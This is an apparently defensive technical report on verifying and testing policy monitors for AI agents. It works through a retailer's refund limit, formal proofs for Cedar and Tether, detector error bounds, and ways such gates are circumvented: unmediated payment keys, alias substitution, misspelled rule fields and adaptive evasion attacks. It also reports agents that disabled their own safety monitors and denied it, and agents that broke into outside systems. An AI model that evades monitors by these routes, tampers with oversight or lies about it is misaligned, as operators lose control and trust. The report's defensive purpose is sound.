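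According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. To check whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 89% of cases. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

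Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code, so a supervisor approving the use of real money might do better. But the decline within a session is hard to dismiss, and incident reports also show problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files.

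Asking for approval less often is the obvious remedy, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" settings relieve users while widening what the agent can do without their noticing. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by reversibility and potential damage. Fixed rules refuse the dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. For the retailer, reading an order needs no approval, emailing one customer's data to another is never allowed, and a refund above the limit goes to a supervisor.

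An approval request should show more than the next action, because an action can look acceptable alone and still complete something the user forbade (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). A supervisor who sees only "refund $150" can't know that it is the second refund on the order. The request should also state the total so far, the recipient and the reason. The approval must still be valid when the money moves.

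Approving a whole plan is another way to reduce the number of requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of single actions. Many of those rejections may reflect taste, but they suggest that people read the plans. The monitor still has to check each step, because an agent can depart from an approved plan.

The retailer can measure its supervisors the way Anthropic measured its testers, by occasionally planting a refund request that they should reject and making sure no money moves if they approve it. If the supervisors miss most of these requests, the retailer shouldn't count human approval as a safeguard for large refunds until they receive fewer requests or better information.

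## Verifying that the rule governs every action

A refund that never reaches the monitor avoids every rule, whereas a supervisor who approves a bad refund weakens only one safeguard. The retailer therefore needs evidence that its monitor checks every refund, receives the right facts and decides correctly. Proofs can supply some of this evidence, and the rest comes from tests or from assumptions that a verifier has to accept.

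### What the guarantee says

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that if the policy derives a denial for a proposed action, that action never executes. Let *D*ₐ be the facts the monitor has when it checks action *a*, and let Eval(*P*, *D*ₐ) be everything that policy *P* derives from them:

Deny(*a*) ∈ Eval(*P*, *D*ₐ) ⇒ *a* does not take effect

This concerns the facts the monitor received, whereas the retailer cares about the true ones. Complete mediation and faithful observation close that gap:

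1. Suppose a refund takes effect.
2. By complete mediation, the monitor checked it first.
3. The monitor releases an action only if it derives no denial from its facts.
4. By faithful observation, those facts match the truth in everything the policy uses.
5. So the policy, applied to the true facts, doesn't deny this refund.

Step 2 fails if a script pays customers with its own key. Step 3 fails if the monitor's code is wrong, or if the system lets actions through whenever the monitor crashes or times out. Step 4 fails if the monitor's total leaves out yesterday's refund.

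The guarantee works in one direction only. It doesn't promise that an allowed refund is a good idea.

### Listing every route to an effect

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) defines complete mediation by effects instead of tools. Two actions are effect-equivalent if they have the same effects. For example, an email, a web request, a shell command and a message to another agent could all send the same file out of the company. If even one reachable route avoids the check, the guarantee fails for that effect, because an attacker can take that route.

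The retailer's inventory should therefore start from the effect, "money leaves the refund account", and work backwards:

| Route | Why a list of refund tools may miss it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | It doesn't | Check each call |
| Script that contacts the payment service | The agent writes it during the run | Keep the key away from the agent |
| Browser with a login to the payment website | Its name is "browser" | Remove the login or make it read-only |
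| Order-cancellation tool | The shop's software refunds cancelled orders automatically | Apply the refund rule to cancellations |
| Another agent that can issue refunds | It belongs to another team | Use the same monitor for both |
| Job that resends failed refunds | No agent calls it | Check again before it pays |

Zheng and Yang recommend testing which effects an agent can reach, not only which tool names are registered. The retailer could set the monitor to refuse every refund, then try to move one dollar to a test account by each route in the table. A test of the refund tool alone would pass even if another route still worked. The tester should check for the transfer in the payment service's records, not in the monitor's log.

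These tests cover only the routes that someone listed. Giving the monitor the only working key also covers routes nobody thought of, provided the monitor uses it only for refunds it has allowed. The retailer can check that no other key works by listing the active keys at the payment service, and can revoke any others it finds. It would probably find that the shop's software has its own key for refunding cancelled orders, and those refunds would have to go through the monitor too.

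Zheng and Yang's prototype shows how much depends on complete mediation. They generated 2,560 attacks from 32 kinds of fault in four settings, such as payments and email, and the complete system let no harmful effect through. When they made mediation incomplete, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting became exploitable again. They stress that the complete system's zero rate does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. No language model took part, and the 20 attacks for each combination came from one template. Zheng and Yang co-founded ZAST.AI, which publishes the prototype. Nobody has proved that the prototype's code matches their formal model.

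### Getting the facts right

Even when a monitor checks every request, the service can carry out something different from what the monitor approved. In one of Zheng and Yang's examples, a gateway approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`. An adapter, which translates requests into the payment service's format, then replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account. The service doesn't detect the substitution because the adapter's signature is valid and the tool is permitted.

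They tested a setup with a policy check before the adapter and, after it, a single-use permit for the exact payment. Harmful effects still occurred in 65.6% of the attacks, because nothing connected the approved payment with the final one. In the full system, a directory signs a statement that a given alias stands for a given account, and the verifier checks both values against it, so the directory must be trusted. The retailer could avoid the problem by having its monitor check the final request, which contains the actual card or account number.

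Requests can also lose information before they reach the monitor. If the orchestrator drops the order number from refund requests, the monitor cannot distinguish a second refund on one order from a first refund on another. It will allow both or block both, and either way it will be wrong about one of them. No later component can fix this unless it can recover the number from a reliable source. The monitor should refuse requests that lack a field its rules need.

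Sometimes the monitor can't know a fact exactly and must err in one direction. Palumbo and colleagues describe extra links in FORGE's graph of influences as conservative, because they may cause more blocking. This holds when a link counts against an action, as with secret data, but not when a rule allows an action because it depends on an approval. FORGE links everything a model writes to its whole history, so one approval early in a conversation could count for every later refund, unless the rule also compares the order and the amount. For each fact, rule writers should ask which kind of error would let a forbidden action through.

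The retailer can test its own facts with a few awkward cases. It might issue one refund through the agent, one by hand and one that fails, then compare the monitor's total with the payment service's.

### How Cedar's developers checked its engine

Even when the facts are right, the software that evaluates the rules may contain bugs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind Cedar, the language of AWS's gateway, checked the software. They wrote a simple working model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, then tested whether the production code, written in Rust, behaves like the model. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693.

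They proved seven properties:

- If a request satisfies any forbid rule, the engine denies it.
- If a request satisfies no permit rule, the engine denies it.
- If the engine allows a request, the request satisfied some permit rule.
- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- The engine can evaluate only the rules relevant to a request and reach the same decision as with all of them.
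- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
- Every function finishes.

The fifth property, which the developers call sound slicing, protects against wrongly skipping a relevant rule. *Cedar* (2024) reports that one form of skipping irrelevant rules made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. But an error in choosing the rules could leave out the one that forbids large refunds, and the omission would be hard to notice.

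The team uses differential random testing to check the production code against the model. A program generates a policy, some data and a request, and gives them to both versions. If the answers differ, at least one version has a bug. Purely random inputs would mostly mention users and fields that don't exist, so they would test little besides error handling. One generator therefore creates a schema first and then data, rules and requests that fit it. Another allows conditions with type errors. The tests run for six hours a day on each target, producing millions of inputs for most targets.

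Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Testing found 21 more, 10 by comparing the code with the model and 11 by testing the code directly. Six of the 11 appeared when the team printed a policy as text and parsed it again. The parser has no Lean model, so no proof shows that the engine reads the text of a rule correctly.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code itself, but the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. Running the Lean version in production would have meant relying on a small pool of developers and on generated C code, where memory errors are easy to make. Their compromise seems sensible, because agreement between the two versions on millions of inputs is strong evidence for ordinary rules, although it can't rule out a rare disagreement.

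Even a correct engine can allow an action that the rule writer meant to forbid. If a Cedar rule causes an error during evaluation, the engine ignores that rule. Suppose the retailer has one rule that permits refunds and another that forbids them when `order.totl` is over the limit. Because of the misspelling, the field doesn't exist, so the engine ignores the second rule and allows a $900 refund. This is consistent with all seven proofs, since the request never satisfied the forbid rule. The validator would reject the misspelled rule, but its guarantee against type errors holds only if every request fits the schema, so the retailer has to check the requests too.

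### What Tether proves about its engine

*Tether* needs no such comparison, because its monitor runs the Lean definitions themselves. The proofs about its engine hold for every policy in the language. They show that rule order doesn't matter, that nothing can override a required policy's refusal, and that adding a permissive rule never removes a refusal by a team's own rules.

Another proof concerns what happens to the labels after a refusal. Let *S* be the monitor's current record of labels and rights, and let δ(*S*, *a*) be the updated record after action *a*:

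next record = δ(*S*, *a*) if the policy allows *a*, and *S* if it denies *a*

Suppose `report.txt` contains the server inventory and is labeled Sensitive. The agent tries to copy a public template over it, and a rule blocks the copy. The proof shows that the monitor then leaves the label unchanged. Otherwise, the report would be labeled Public with the inventory still inside, and the next upload would go through.

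It covers one action at a time, but one shell command can produce several. If the monitor refuses the third action of a command, *Tether* discards the file changes from the whole command. The software around the monitor then also has to undo any label changes from the first two actions.

### From a real command to the action the monitor judges

The proofs about *Tether* start from actions such as "copy this file to that one". The agent, however, runs shell commands, and a component called Isolate has to work out from their system calls which actions took place. Suppose the agent passes the inventory through a chain of programs:

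```
cat data/servers.csv | cat | cat > scratch/tmp.csv
```

The last program in the chain never opens the inventory. If Isolate failed to follow the data through the chain, it would record a write with no source file:

| | Isolate follows the chain | Isolate loses the source |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | Copy from `servers.csv` to `tmp.csv` | Write to `tmp.csv` |
| Label of `tmp.csv` | Sensitive | Public |
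| Later upload to GitHub | Deny | Allow |

The engine behaves correctly in both columns, so no proof about the engine or its policy would reveal the leak. The researchers call the translation from system calls to actions a semantic contract, and their guarantees hold only if Isolate fulfils it.

They test it by fuzzing, which means running the software on large numbers of generated inputs. Each test works as follows:

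1. A program generates a flow of data between files, so the correct answer is known in advance. For example, the inventory goes to a temporary file and from there to the report.
2. It writes this flow directly as abstract actions and runs them through the monitor, which gives a reference decision and reference labels.
3. It turns the same flow into a real script, choosing a random mechanism for each step, such as a copy command, a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the operating system.
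4. Isolate runs the script and infers the actions, and the monitor judges those.
5. The test compares the two decisions and the two sets of labels.

The flow ends with an action that the policy should refuse, such as uploading the report, so that a lost label also produces a wrong decision. The dangerous result is when the reference decision is "deny" but the real script gets "allow".

The researchers found several gaps in Isolate through fuzzing and a hostile agent's attempts to get past the monitor. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. But a fuzzer can only use the mechanisms built into it. If the researchers overlooked a mechanism in both Isolate and the fuzzer, every test would still pass. The *Tether* paper also doesn't report how many scripts the fuzzer ran, which a verifier would want to know.

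If the monitor can't observe something, blocking it is safer than guessing. Linux has ways to move data that bypass the usual read and write calls, including shared memory, and *Tether* blocks access to them. Isolate deliberately ignores some reads, such as those every program makes at startup. A reviewer should read that list of exceptions as carefully as the policy.

### Rules that depend on fallible detectors

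Some facts come from detectors that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the retailer runs two detectors on outgoing emails to find data about other customers. The first misses 2% of the emails that contain such data, and the second misses 3%. Such an email gets out only if both detectors miss it.

If the misses are independent, this happens in 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 of cases, or 0.06%. But both detectors may fail on the same emails, for instance those with the data in a scanned image. Without information about how the errors are related, we can only say:

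max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ probability that both miss ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Here *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.03, so the probability that both detectors miss could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Among 10,000 emails with private data, we would expect 6 leaks if the misses were independent, but the guaranteed upper bound is 200. The second detector may help a great deal in practice, but it doesn't lower that bound. The retailer can get a tighter bound by running both detectors on the same test emails and counting how often both miss.

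Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to whole runs in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2.

| Assumption | Risk from file A | Risk that the combined file is sensitive |
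|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2% |
| Worst case | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 30% |

A monitor that blocks at 30% would let the file through if it assumed independence. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, and the two sources of risk never coincide. Correlation therefore doesn't always increase risk. If a leak requires both failures, the risk is highest when they coincide as often as possible, but if either failure is enough, the risk is highest when they coincide as rarely as possible.

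An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that their estimate is never below the true worst case. Every possible joint distribution still satisfies the simplified constraints, so the maximum under those constraints can't be smaller. So if the estimate is within the retailer's limit, the true risk is too.

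They tested the method on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, 197 from Intercode and 377 from ATBench. With a risk limit of 50%, the results were:

| Method | Intercode: risky actions blocked | Intercode: blocks that were necessary | ATBench: risky actions blocked | ATBench: blocks that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn each probability into yes or no first | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
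| Assume independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| New method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Risky" here means that the exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, not that data leaked. The new method's 100% in the blocking columns therefore follows from the proof. The more informative result is that at least 98.3% of its blocks were necessary across the two benchmarks and limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, compared with about 1 and 7 seconds for Praline. However, the researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, for which they couldn't compute the exact answer.

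The bound gets weaker as a run gets longer. If an agent sends 50 emails that each have a 2% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 64% if the errors are independent, but the worst-case bound is 100%. A monitor with any lower limit would block the agent unless someone supplies evidence about how the errors are related.

The individual error rates also need evidence. If a detector misses 20 of 1,000 test emails, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be higher. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend a Clopper-Pearson bound, which accounts for sample size. Here the upper bound is about 2.9% at 95% confidence, provided the test emails resemble the real ones.

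The biggest assumption behind these bounds is that attackers can't influence the detectors' errors. A customer who tries many wordings may find one that gets past both detectors every time, which would make the 2% figure meaningless for that customer. I'd treat the bounds as useful for accidents but weak against deliberate attacks.

 

### Proved, tested or assumed

The checklist below sorts the claims behind the refund limit and the email rule. For each claim, a verifier can ask for the item in the last column.

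| Claim | Status | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| With complete mediation, faithful observation and a working monitor, a refund that the policy denies doesn't take effect | Proved | A statement of all three conditions next to the claim |
| In Cedar's model, a satisfied forbid rule always leads to a denial | Proved | A fresh run of the Lean proofs, which takes about three minutes |
| In *Tether*'s engine, a denied action leaves the labels unchanged | Proved | The Lean proof for the version in use |
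| Two detectors together miss no more than the better one does alone | Proved | Nothing further, once the individual rates are known |
| Cedar's production code agrees with its model | Tested | Results of the random tests for the version in use |
| The engine reads the text of a rule correctly | Tested | Results of the parser tests, and the validator's output for this policy |
| The monitor infers the right action from a shell command | Tested | The mechanisms that the fuzzer covers, and the list of ignored reads |
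| No listed route moves money without the monitor | Tested | The inventory, and the results with every refund refused |
| The monitor's refund total is correct | Tested | A comparison with the payment service's records |
| Each detector misses no more than the stated share | Tested | The number of test cases and the upper bound |
| The inventory of routes is complete | Assumed, unless only the monitor holds a working key | The payment service's list of active keys |
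| Nobody has copied the monitor's key | Assumed | Who can read the key, and when it last changed |
| The operating system, compilers and payment service work correctly | Assumed | A list of these components and their versions |
| Attackers can't influence the detectors' errors | Assumed | The reason for believing it |
| The rule says what the finance team meant | Assumed | The team's own decisions on a set of sample cases |

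## Testing whether the layer can be circumvented

A policy layer can fail without any error in its logic. The retailer's monitor can apply every rule correctly while money leaves by a route it doesn't cover, or while it allows a request whose harm no rule describes. The failures fall into six classes:

| Failure | Example at the retailer | Main defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect takes an unmediated route | The shop's software refunds a cancelled order without asking the monitor | Only the monitor holds a working key | Keys nobody knows about, and tools the check skips |
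| The monitor misdescribes an action | A call recorded as "update order" also pays the customer | Refuse whatever the monitor can't interpret | Actions it interprets wrongly |
| Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | Three refunds of $150 on one order | Running totals and labels | Combinations that no rule connects |
| Someone interferes with the policy or the monitor | The agent can edit the file that holds the limit | Keep both where the agent can't write | Flaws in the trusted components |
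| Someone misuses the channel that installs rules | Planted text leads to permission for a new payee | Signed policies, and approval for expansions | A careless approval or a stolen key |
| The harm breaks no formal rule | The agent refunds $150 for a kettle that works perfectly well | A judge model, human review or a lower limit | Errors of judgement |

### What gets past each defence

A gate can fail to check an action that it is believed to cover. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) put a gate in front of an agent's banking tools that allowed transfers only to listed accounts. The three attacks that succeeded all changed the user's password. The gate classed password changes as high-risk, but its rule checked recipients against the list, and a password change has no recipient. On AgentDojo's email tool, the check never ran because the gate looked for a field named `recipient` and the tool used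 `recipients`. Such a gap doesn't make the gate refuse legitimate actions, so it can go unnoticed until someone tests each tool.

If the monitor might misdescribe an action, refusing it is the cautious choice. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a set of guardrails with Lean proofs, stops calls to tools whose effects it can't model, such as general shell commands. Such calls made up 13% of those it stopped on DTap, a benchmark that includes attacks. This also blocks legitimate uses of these tools. *Tether* instead interprets shell commands and records both the numerical address and the domain name of each network destination, so a forged name can't hide the real address. Neither approach helps when the monitor gives a wrong description with high confidence, or when the description was correct at the check but has since gone out of date, as in stale authorisation.

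Combinations of actions are harder to catch because each step looks harmless. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a company database and to update a project on GitHub. The monitor refuses the combination because it could send sensitive data to an outside service. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks in the STAC benchmark, which chain individually harmless calls, succeed more than 90% of the time. According to the paper, any rule about history requires an intact record of where data came from. The retailer's running total catches split refunds, but it won't connect a refund with store credit from another agent unless someone has written a rule for that and both agents write to the same record.

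Agents have already interfered with their own monitors, more or less by accident. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two internal coding jobs in October 2026. One agent, under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. These tools were meant to detect misbehaviour, not enforce a policy, but an enforcing monitor would have the same weakness if the agent could tamper with it.

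The usual defence is to run the monitor under an account the agent can't use, and to block all actions whenever the monitor stops. But the agent can still send requests to the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted components. Their interfaces must withstand hostile input, as an operating system's kernel must. *Tether*'s guarantee covers an attacker who knows the whole policy, but not flaws in the kernel or escapes from the sandbox.

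The channel that installs rules needs protection from the text an agent reads, as well as from people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which content from an untrusted website got into the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app, which the app presumably treated as a trusted record of the user's preferences. The user's later conversations then went to an attacker. A policy is also vulnerable in this way if a model updates it from what it reads.

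*Sapien* (2026) is a policy engine that can leave part of a rule open until the agent has more information. Its security analysis assumes the worst case, in which an attacker controls the agent and can make any call the policy allows. Under that assumption, it blocks 93.2–95.2% of 949 AgentDojo attacks, depending on the model that writes the policy, compared with 82.7–86.8% for a plain list of allowed tools. Some of the remaining attacks succeed because the user asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, so a model completed the rule from text the attacker could have written. Others succeed because the rule was looser than necessary. These make up 1.8% of attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on another benchmark, Toolathlon, where policies often named only the folder or repository, so the attacker could change other files in it.

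### Harm that breaks no rule

*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, gives an example of the last class. In one attacked run on AgentDojo's travel tasks, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request. The written policy didn't forbid this, so the gate allowed the email. *Agenra* notes that an independent check of the outcome may expose a missing requirement, but the monitor can't enforce that requirement.

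Sometimes a rule is missing because nobody could write it formally. *Tether* estimates that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require judging content, which no formal monitor does.

36.3% of runs use background processes and 71.5% use databases. *Tether* can't follow data through these, but it can detect that the agent is using them and either block the action or ask a person. That would be safe but very disruptive on LinuxArena.

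The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of all the runs that the researchers could replay or only of those outside the main comparison. The percentages also don't measure how many attacks would succeed, since a run can need judgement of content and still be harmless. They do show that the gap is too large to treat as a rare exception for coding agents. The researchers suggest adding a trusted classifier, but any guarantee about the decisions it handles would then depend on the classifier being right.

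The retailer's monitor also can't verify whether a kettle is really broken. The limit caps the loss on each order but doesn't prevent it.

### An attacker that reacts to refusals

*Tether*'s comparison with Auto Mode used recorded attacks, which can't change after a refusal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most evaluations in this field for using a fixed attack strategy, and notes that defences typically do worse when the attacker can query the system and refine the attack.

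*Tether* also reports an adaptive test, in which an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to get past the monitor in a small mock environment with a few secret or protected files. In five of the ten tasks, the agent had to send a secret or sensitive file to a fake outside address. In the other five, it had to create, change or delete a protected file. It had up to 15 rounds per task, and a round ended after 30 executed steps or 20 refusals. A second model checked whether each proposed command was a kind *Tether* can interpret. If it wasn't, the system discarded the command and asked for another.

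The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three rounds of repair. The test helped expose gaps in the component that interprets commands, and the researchers could trace each bypass to a specific cause and fix it. With a judge model, by contrast, changing the prompt may stop one attack but leave a similar one working.

The final 0% is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody tried. If the rate counts tasks, none of the ten attacks succeeded, but the true rate for similar tasks could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even that limit is too low, because it assumes a fresh sample and the researchers apparently made their repairs using the same ten tasks. A better test would hold back some tasks until the repairs were finished and use a second attacking model that tends to try different attacks.

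The 0% result also doesn't apply to background processes, database queries or anything else that *Tether* doesn't model, because the scope check removed them. A model did the sorting, so it could have discarded a working attack by mistake before the monitor received it.

The adaptive test covers the step from a real command to an abstract action, which the proofs about *Tether* omit, but only for the commands that one attacker produced.

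### Two zeros with different guarantees

Yin argues that a measured attack success rate of zero describes an outcome, and that the guarantee depends on what produced it. If the model's own judgement stopped the attacks, the defence may fail once something changes that judgement. If a keyword filter stopped them, rewording may defeat it. A gate that reads a record the model can't write will hold as long as the record is sound and the gate covers the action.

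To test this, Yin compared two pairs of defences on an agent that ran on a DeepSeek model. The first pair required a confirmation recorded by the platform for high-risk actions and checked the arguments of each call against fixed lists and ranges. The second pair added a warning to the prompt and filtered for suspicious words. Each faced 30 malicious scenarios in 12 variants, and 20 harmless ones:

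| | Confirmation gate and argument checks | Warning prompt and keyword filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks in which the model proposed a high-risk action | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Harmless scenarios completed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without a defence, 33.3% of attacks succeeded. In the first column, about half of the attacks misled the model, and the gate stopped every resulting action. In the second, the model often proposed the harmful action but left out details that the tool needed, so the action did not run. It also left out needed details when handling harmless requests, so no ordinary work got done.

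Yin then tested both pairs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Of 576 attacks, 25 succeeded without a defence, 11 with the warning and filter, and 3 with the gate and argument checks. Neither pair repeated its earlier zero. The warning and filter had relied on the model's behaviour, while the gate and argument checks failed only on the password changes, which the gate's rule had never covered. On 16 cases from a third benchmark, the warning and filter let one attack through, and the gate and argument checks let none through.

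These numbers support the argument less firmly than the paper's tone suggests. The difference between 3 and 11 successes is borderline (*p* = 0.056 in a two-sided test), and on AgentDojo's other three sets of tasks the gate was not clearly better than no defence. Yin is the sole author, built the main test environment and the defences, and had language models rather than people check the classification of defences. The warning prompt also withstood seven rounds of adaptive attack in the original environment, so the prediction that a stronger attack will break it there remains unconfirmed. The two pairs were also easy to tell apart, because one of them blocked all the harmless work.

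A test covers only some of the possible attacks, and two systems can get the same results on those attacks for unrelated reasons. In Yin's study, a fixed set of attacks understated how often individual defences could be bypassed. The keyword filter let through 20% of fixed attacks and 83.3% after seven rounds of adaptation. The argument check's rate rose from 6.7% to 30%.

### Reading a test report

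Suppose two vendors each tell the retailer that none of 1,000 attacks produced a forbidden refund. In the first test, the agent requested a forbidden refund 600 times and the monitor blocked every request. In the second, the model recognised nearly every attack and requested a forbidden refund only four times, and the monitor blocked all four. If the attempts are independent and typical, the first monitor's failure rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence, while the second's could be as high as 53% because it was tested only four times. The second system may be safer today, but the retailer would have to establish its safety again whenever the model changed.

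The report should state how many attacks reached the monitor and what stopped the rest. If few reached it, the vendor can test the monitor independently of the current model's behavior by using a script to send it forbidden requests directly.

A test should also define what counts as a successful attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that papers use "attack success rate" and similar terms for different things, from planting text in an agent's memory to completing the attack, and recommends stating the denominator and the success condition. The definition can change the result. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks with a Llama model, the benchmark counted 10.5% of attacks as successful with the *NOMOS* gate in place, although no malicious change had gone through. As in FORGE's results, some blocked attempts and some written replies had been counted as successes. The benchmark also made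 the opposite error in nine runs on the workspace tasks, where it didn't count deletions the agent had made on the attacker's orders.

The retailer should also ask whether the attacker could adapt, whether it knew the rules, which cases the testers left out, and how much ordinary work the agent finished under the same settings. If the defence includes a judge model, the retailer should ask whether it comes from the same model family as the agent, since one deceptive text might then fool both. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends recording this, along with the size of the trusted components.

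### When the agent becomes more capable

Palumbo and colleagues assume the agent may attempt anything, so FORGE's guarantee holds even if a more capable model finds cleverer sequences of calls. The same is true of the proof by induction that each order's refunds stay within the limit.

Complete mediation and sound trusted components are assumptions about real software, and a better attacker is more likely to find where they are false. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the agents got through the shared package service by exploiting previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored the reasoning of many other agents but was not running those monitors on these evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three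 organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left internet access open. According to that report, carefully validating access paths and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before this happened. Unlike a proof, a test result becomes less informative over time, because passing against last year's attacker is little evidence about this year's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the OpenAI case shows incomplete mediation and excessive privilege, and doesn't establish that outside controls can't contain capable models at all, as some people conclude. It admits that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services. This argument seems right, but it also means that a guarantee is only as good as the least examined service inside the boundary, and a capable agent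 can examine those services faster than the operator's staff can.

Small trusted components do more to prevent circumvention than better rules do. A payment service that accepts one kind of request from one key gives an agent much less to exploit than a package server with many features.

Better-behaved models are worth having because they attempt to circumvent the layer less often. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production setup and system prompt can make an agent over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in an evaluation based on it. In Yin's terms, though, this is an improvement in behaviour and should not be counted as a guarantee.

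In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective, because no single control should be considered fully robust. It also recommends that organisations have their own agents continuously try to break their security guarantees. The retailer can do this on a smaller scale. It should rerun its attack tests whenever it changes the model, a tool, a credential or the network, and when a markedly stronger attacking model becomes available. It should record the date and the name of the attacking model with each result.

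## Giving an outside verifier evidence

Suppose the retailer's bank wants to know whether the refund agent kept to its limit in March. The bank's auditor can't log in to the retailer's systems, and most of the evidence comes from the company being audited. Attack tests would show how hard the policy layer is to bypass, but not which refunds the agent issued in March.

"Our agent can't refund more than $200" is too vague to check against records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends specifying four things before checking the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The retailer could claim that every refund the agent issued in March kept the total refunded on that order within the limit in version 7 of the refund policy. The auditor then reports whether the records support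 the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecided. If the claim is undecided, the auditor names the missing record.

### The record of one refund

On 4 March, the agent requests a $140 refund for a broken kettle. The monitor looks up earlier refunds on the order, applies the rule and records its decision. It then releases the payment, and the payment service returns a transaction number. To recompute the decision, the auditor needs five fields:

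| Field | Entry | Who writes it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 7, with a hash of its text | Monitor | Hashes the text that the finance team approved and compares |
| Action | Refund $140 on order 5172 to the original card, request 881 | Monitor | Uses these exact values as input |
| Facts used | Refunded so far: $0; limit: $200; no approval for more | Monitor, from the payment service and the approval system | Compares them with those systems' own records |
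| Verdict | Allow, at 10:02:14 | Monitor | Recomputes it: 0 + 140 ≤ 200 |
| Effect | $140 paid at 10:02:15, transaction 60413 | Payment service | Matches the amount, card and request number |

The auditor doesn't have to rerun the language model, because the rule depends only on the request and the facts. Without the facts, the auditor could confirm only that $140 is below $200. If the customer asks for a second $140, the record should show that $140 was already refunded, that the new request was refused, and that no second refund was issued.

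Some published lists of fields require less. Zhao points out that an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on agent identity requires logs to record the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that records that a refund occurred, but not its amount, could meet that minimum.

The preprint *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a record that contains the policy version, the verdict, and hashes of the action and the system's state. Given the same action, policy and state, the monitor always reaches the same verdict, so anyone who has all three can replay the decision. But nobody can recover the action or state from its hash, so the retailer has to keep both as well. In Fatmi's single-machine prototype, writing the record took a median of 0.7 milliseconds.

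### Hashes and signed decisions

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and with a good hash function nobody can find two texts with the same hash. If the retailer gives the bank the hash of version 7 on 1 March, the auditor can later hash the policy text and compare the two hashes, which takes almost no computation. A match proves that the retailer hasn't changed the text since then, but not that the monitor loaded it.

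To sign a decision, the monitor hashes the whole record and signs the hash with a secret key. The auditor checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact record, but the auditor has to trust that only the monitor can use the key.

A policy with a valid signature can be wrong. If version 7 still checks each refund instead of the order's total, all three $150 coffee-machine refunds get signed approvals, and the auditor gets the same results when recomputing the decisions.

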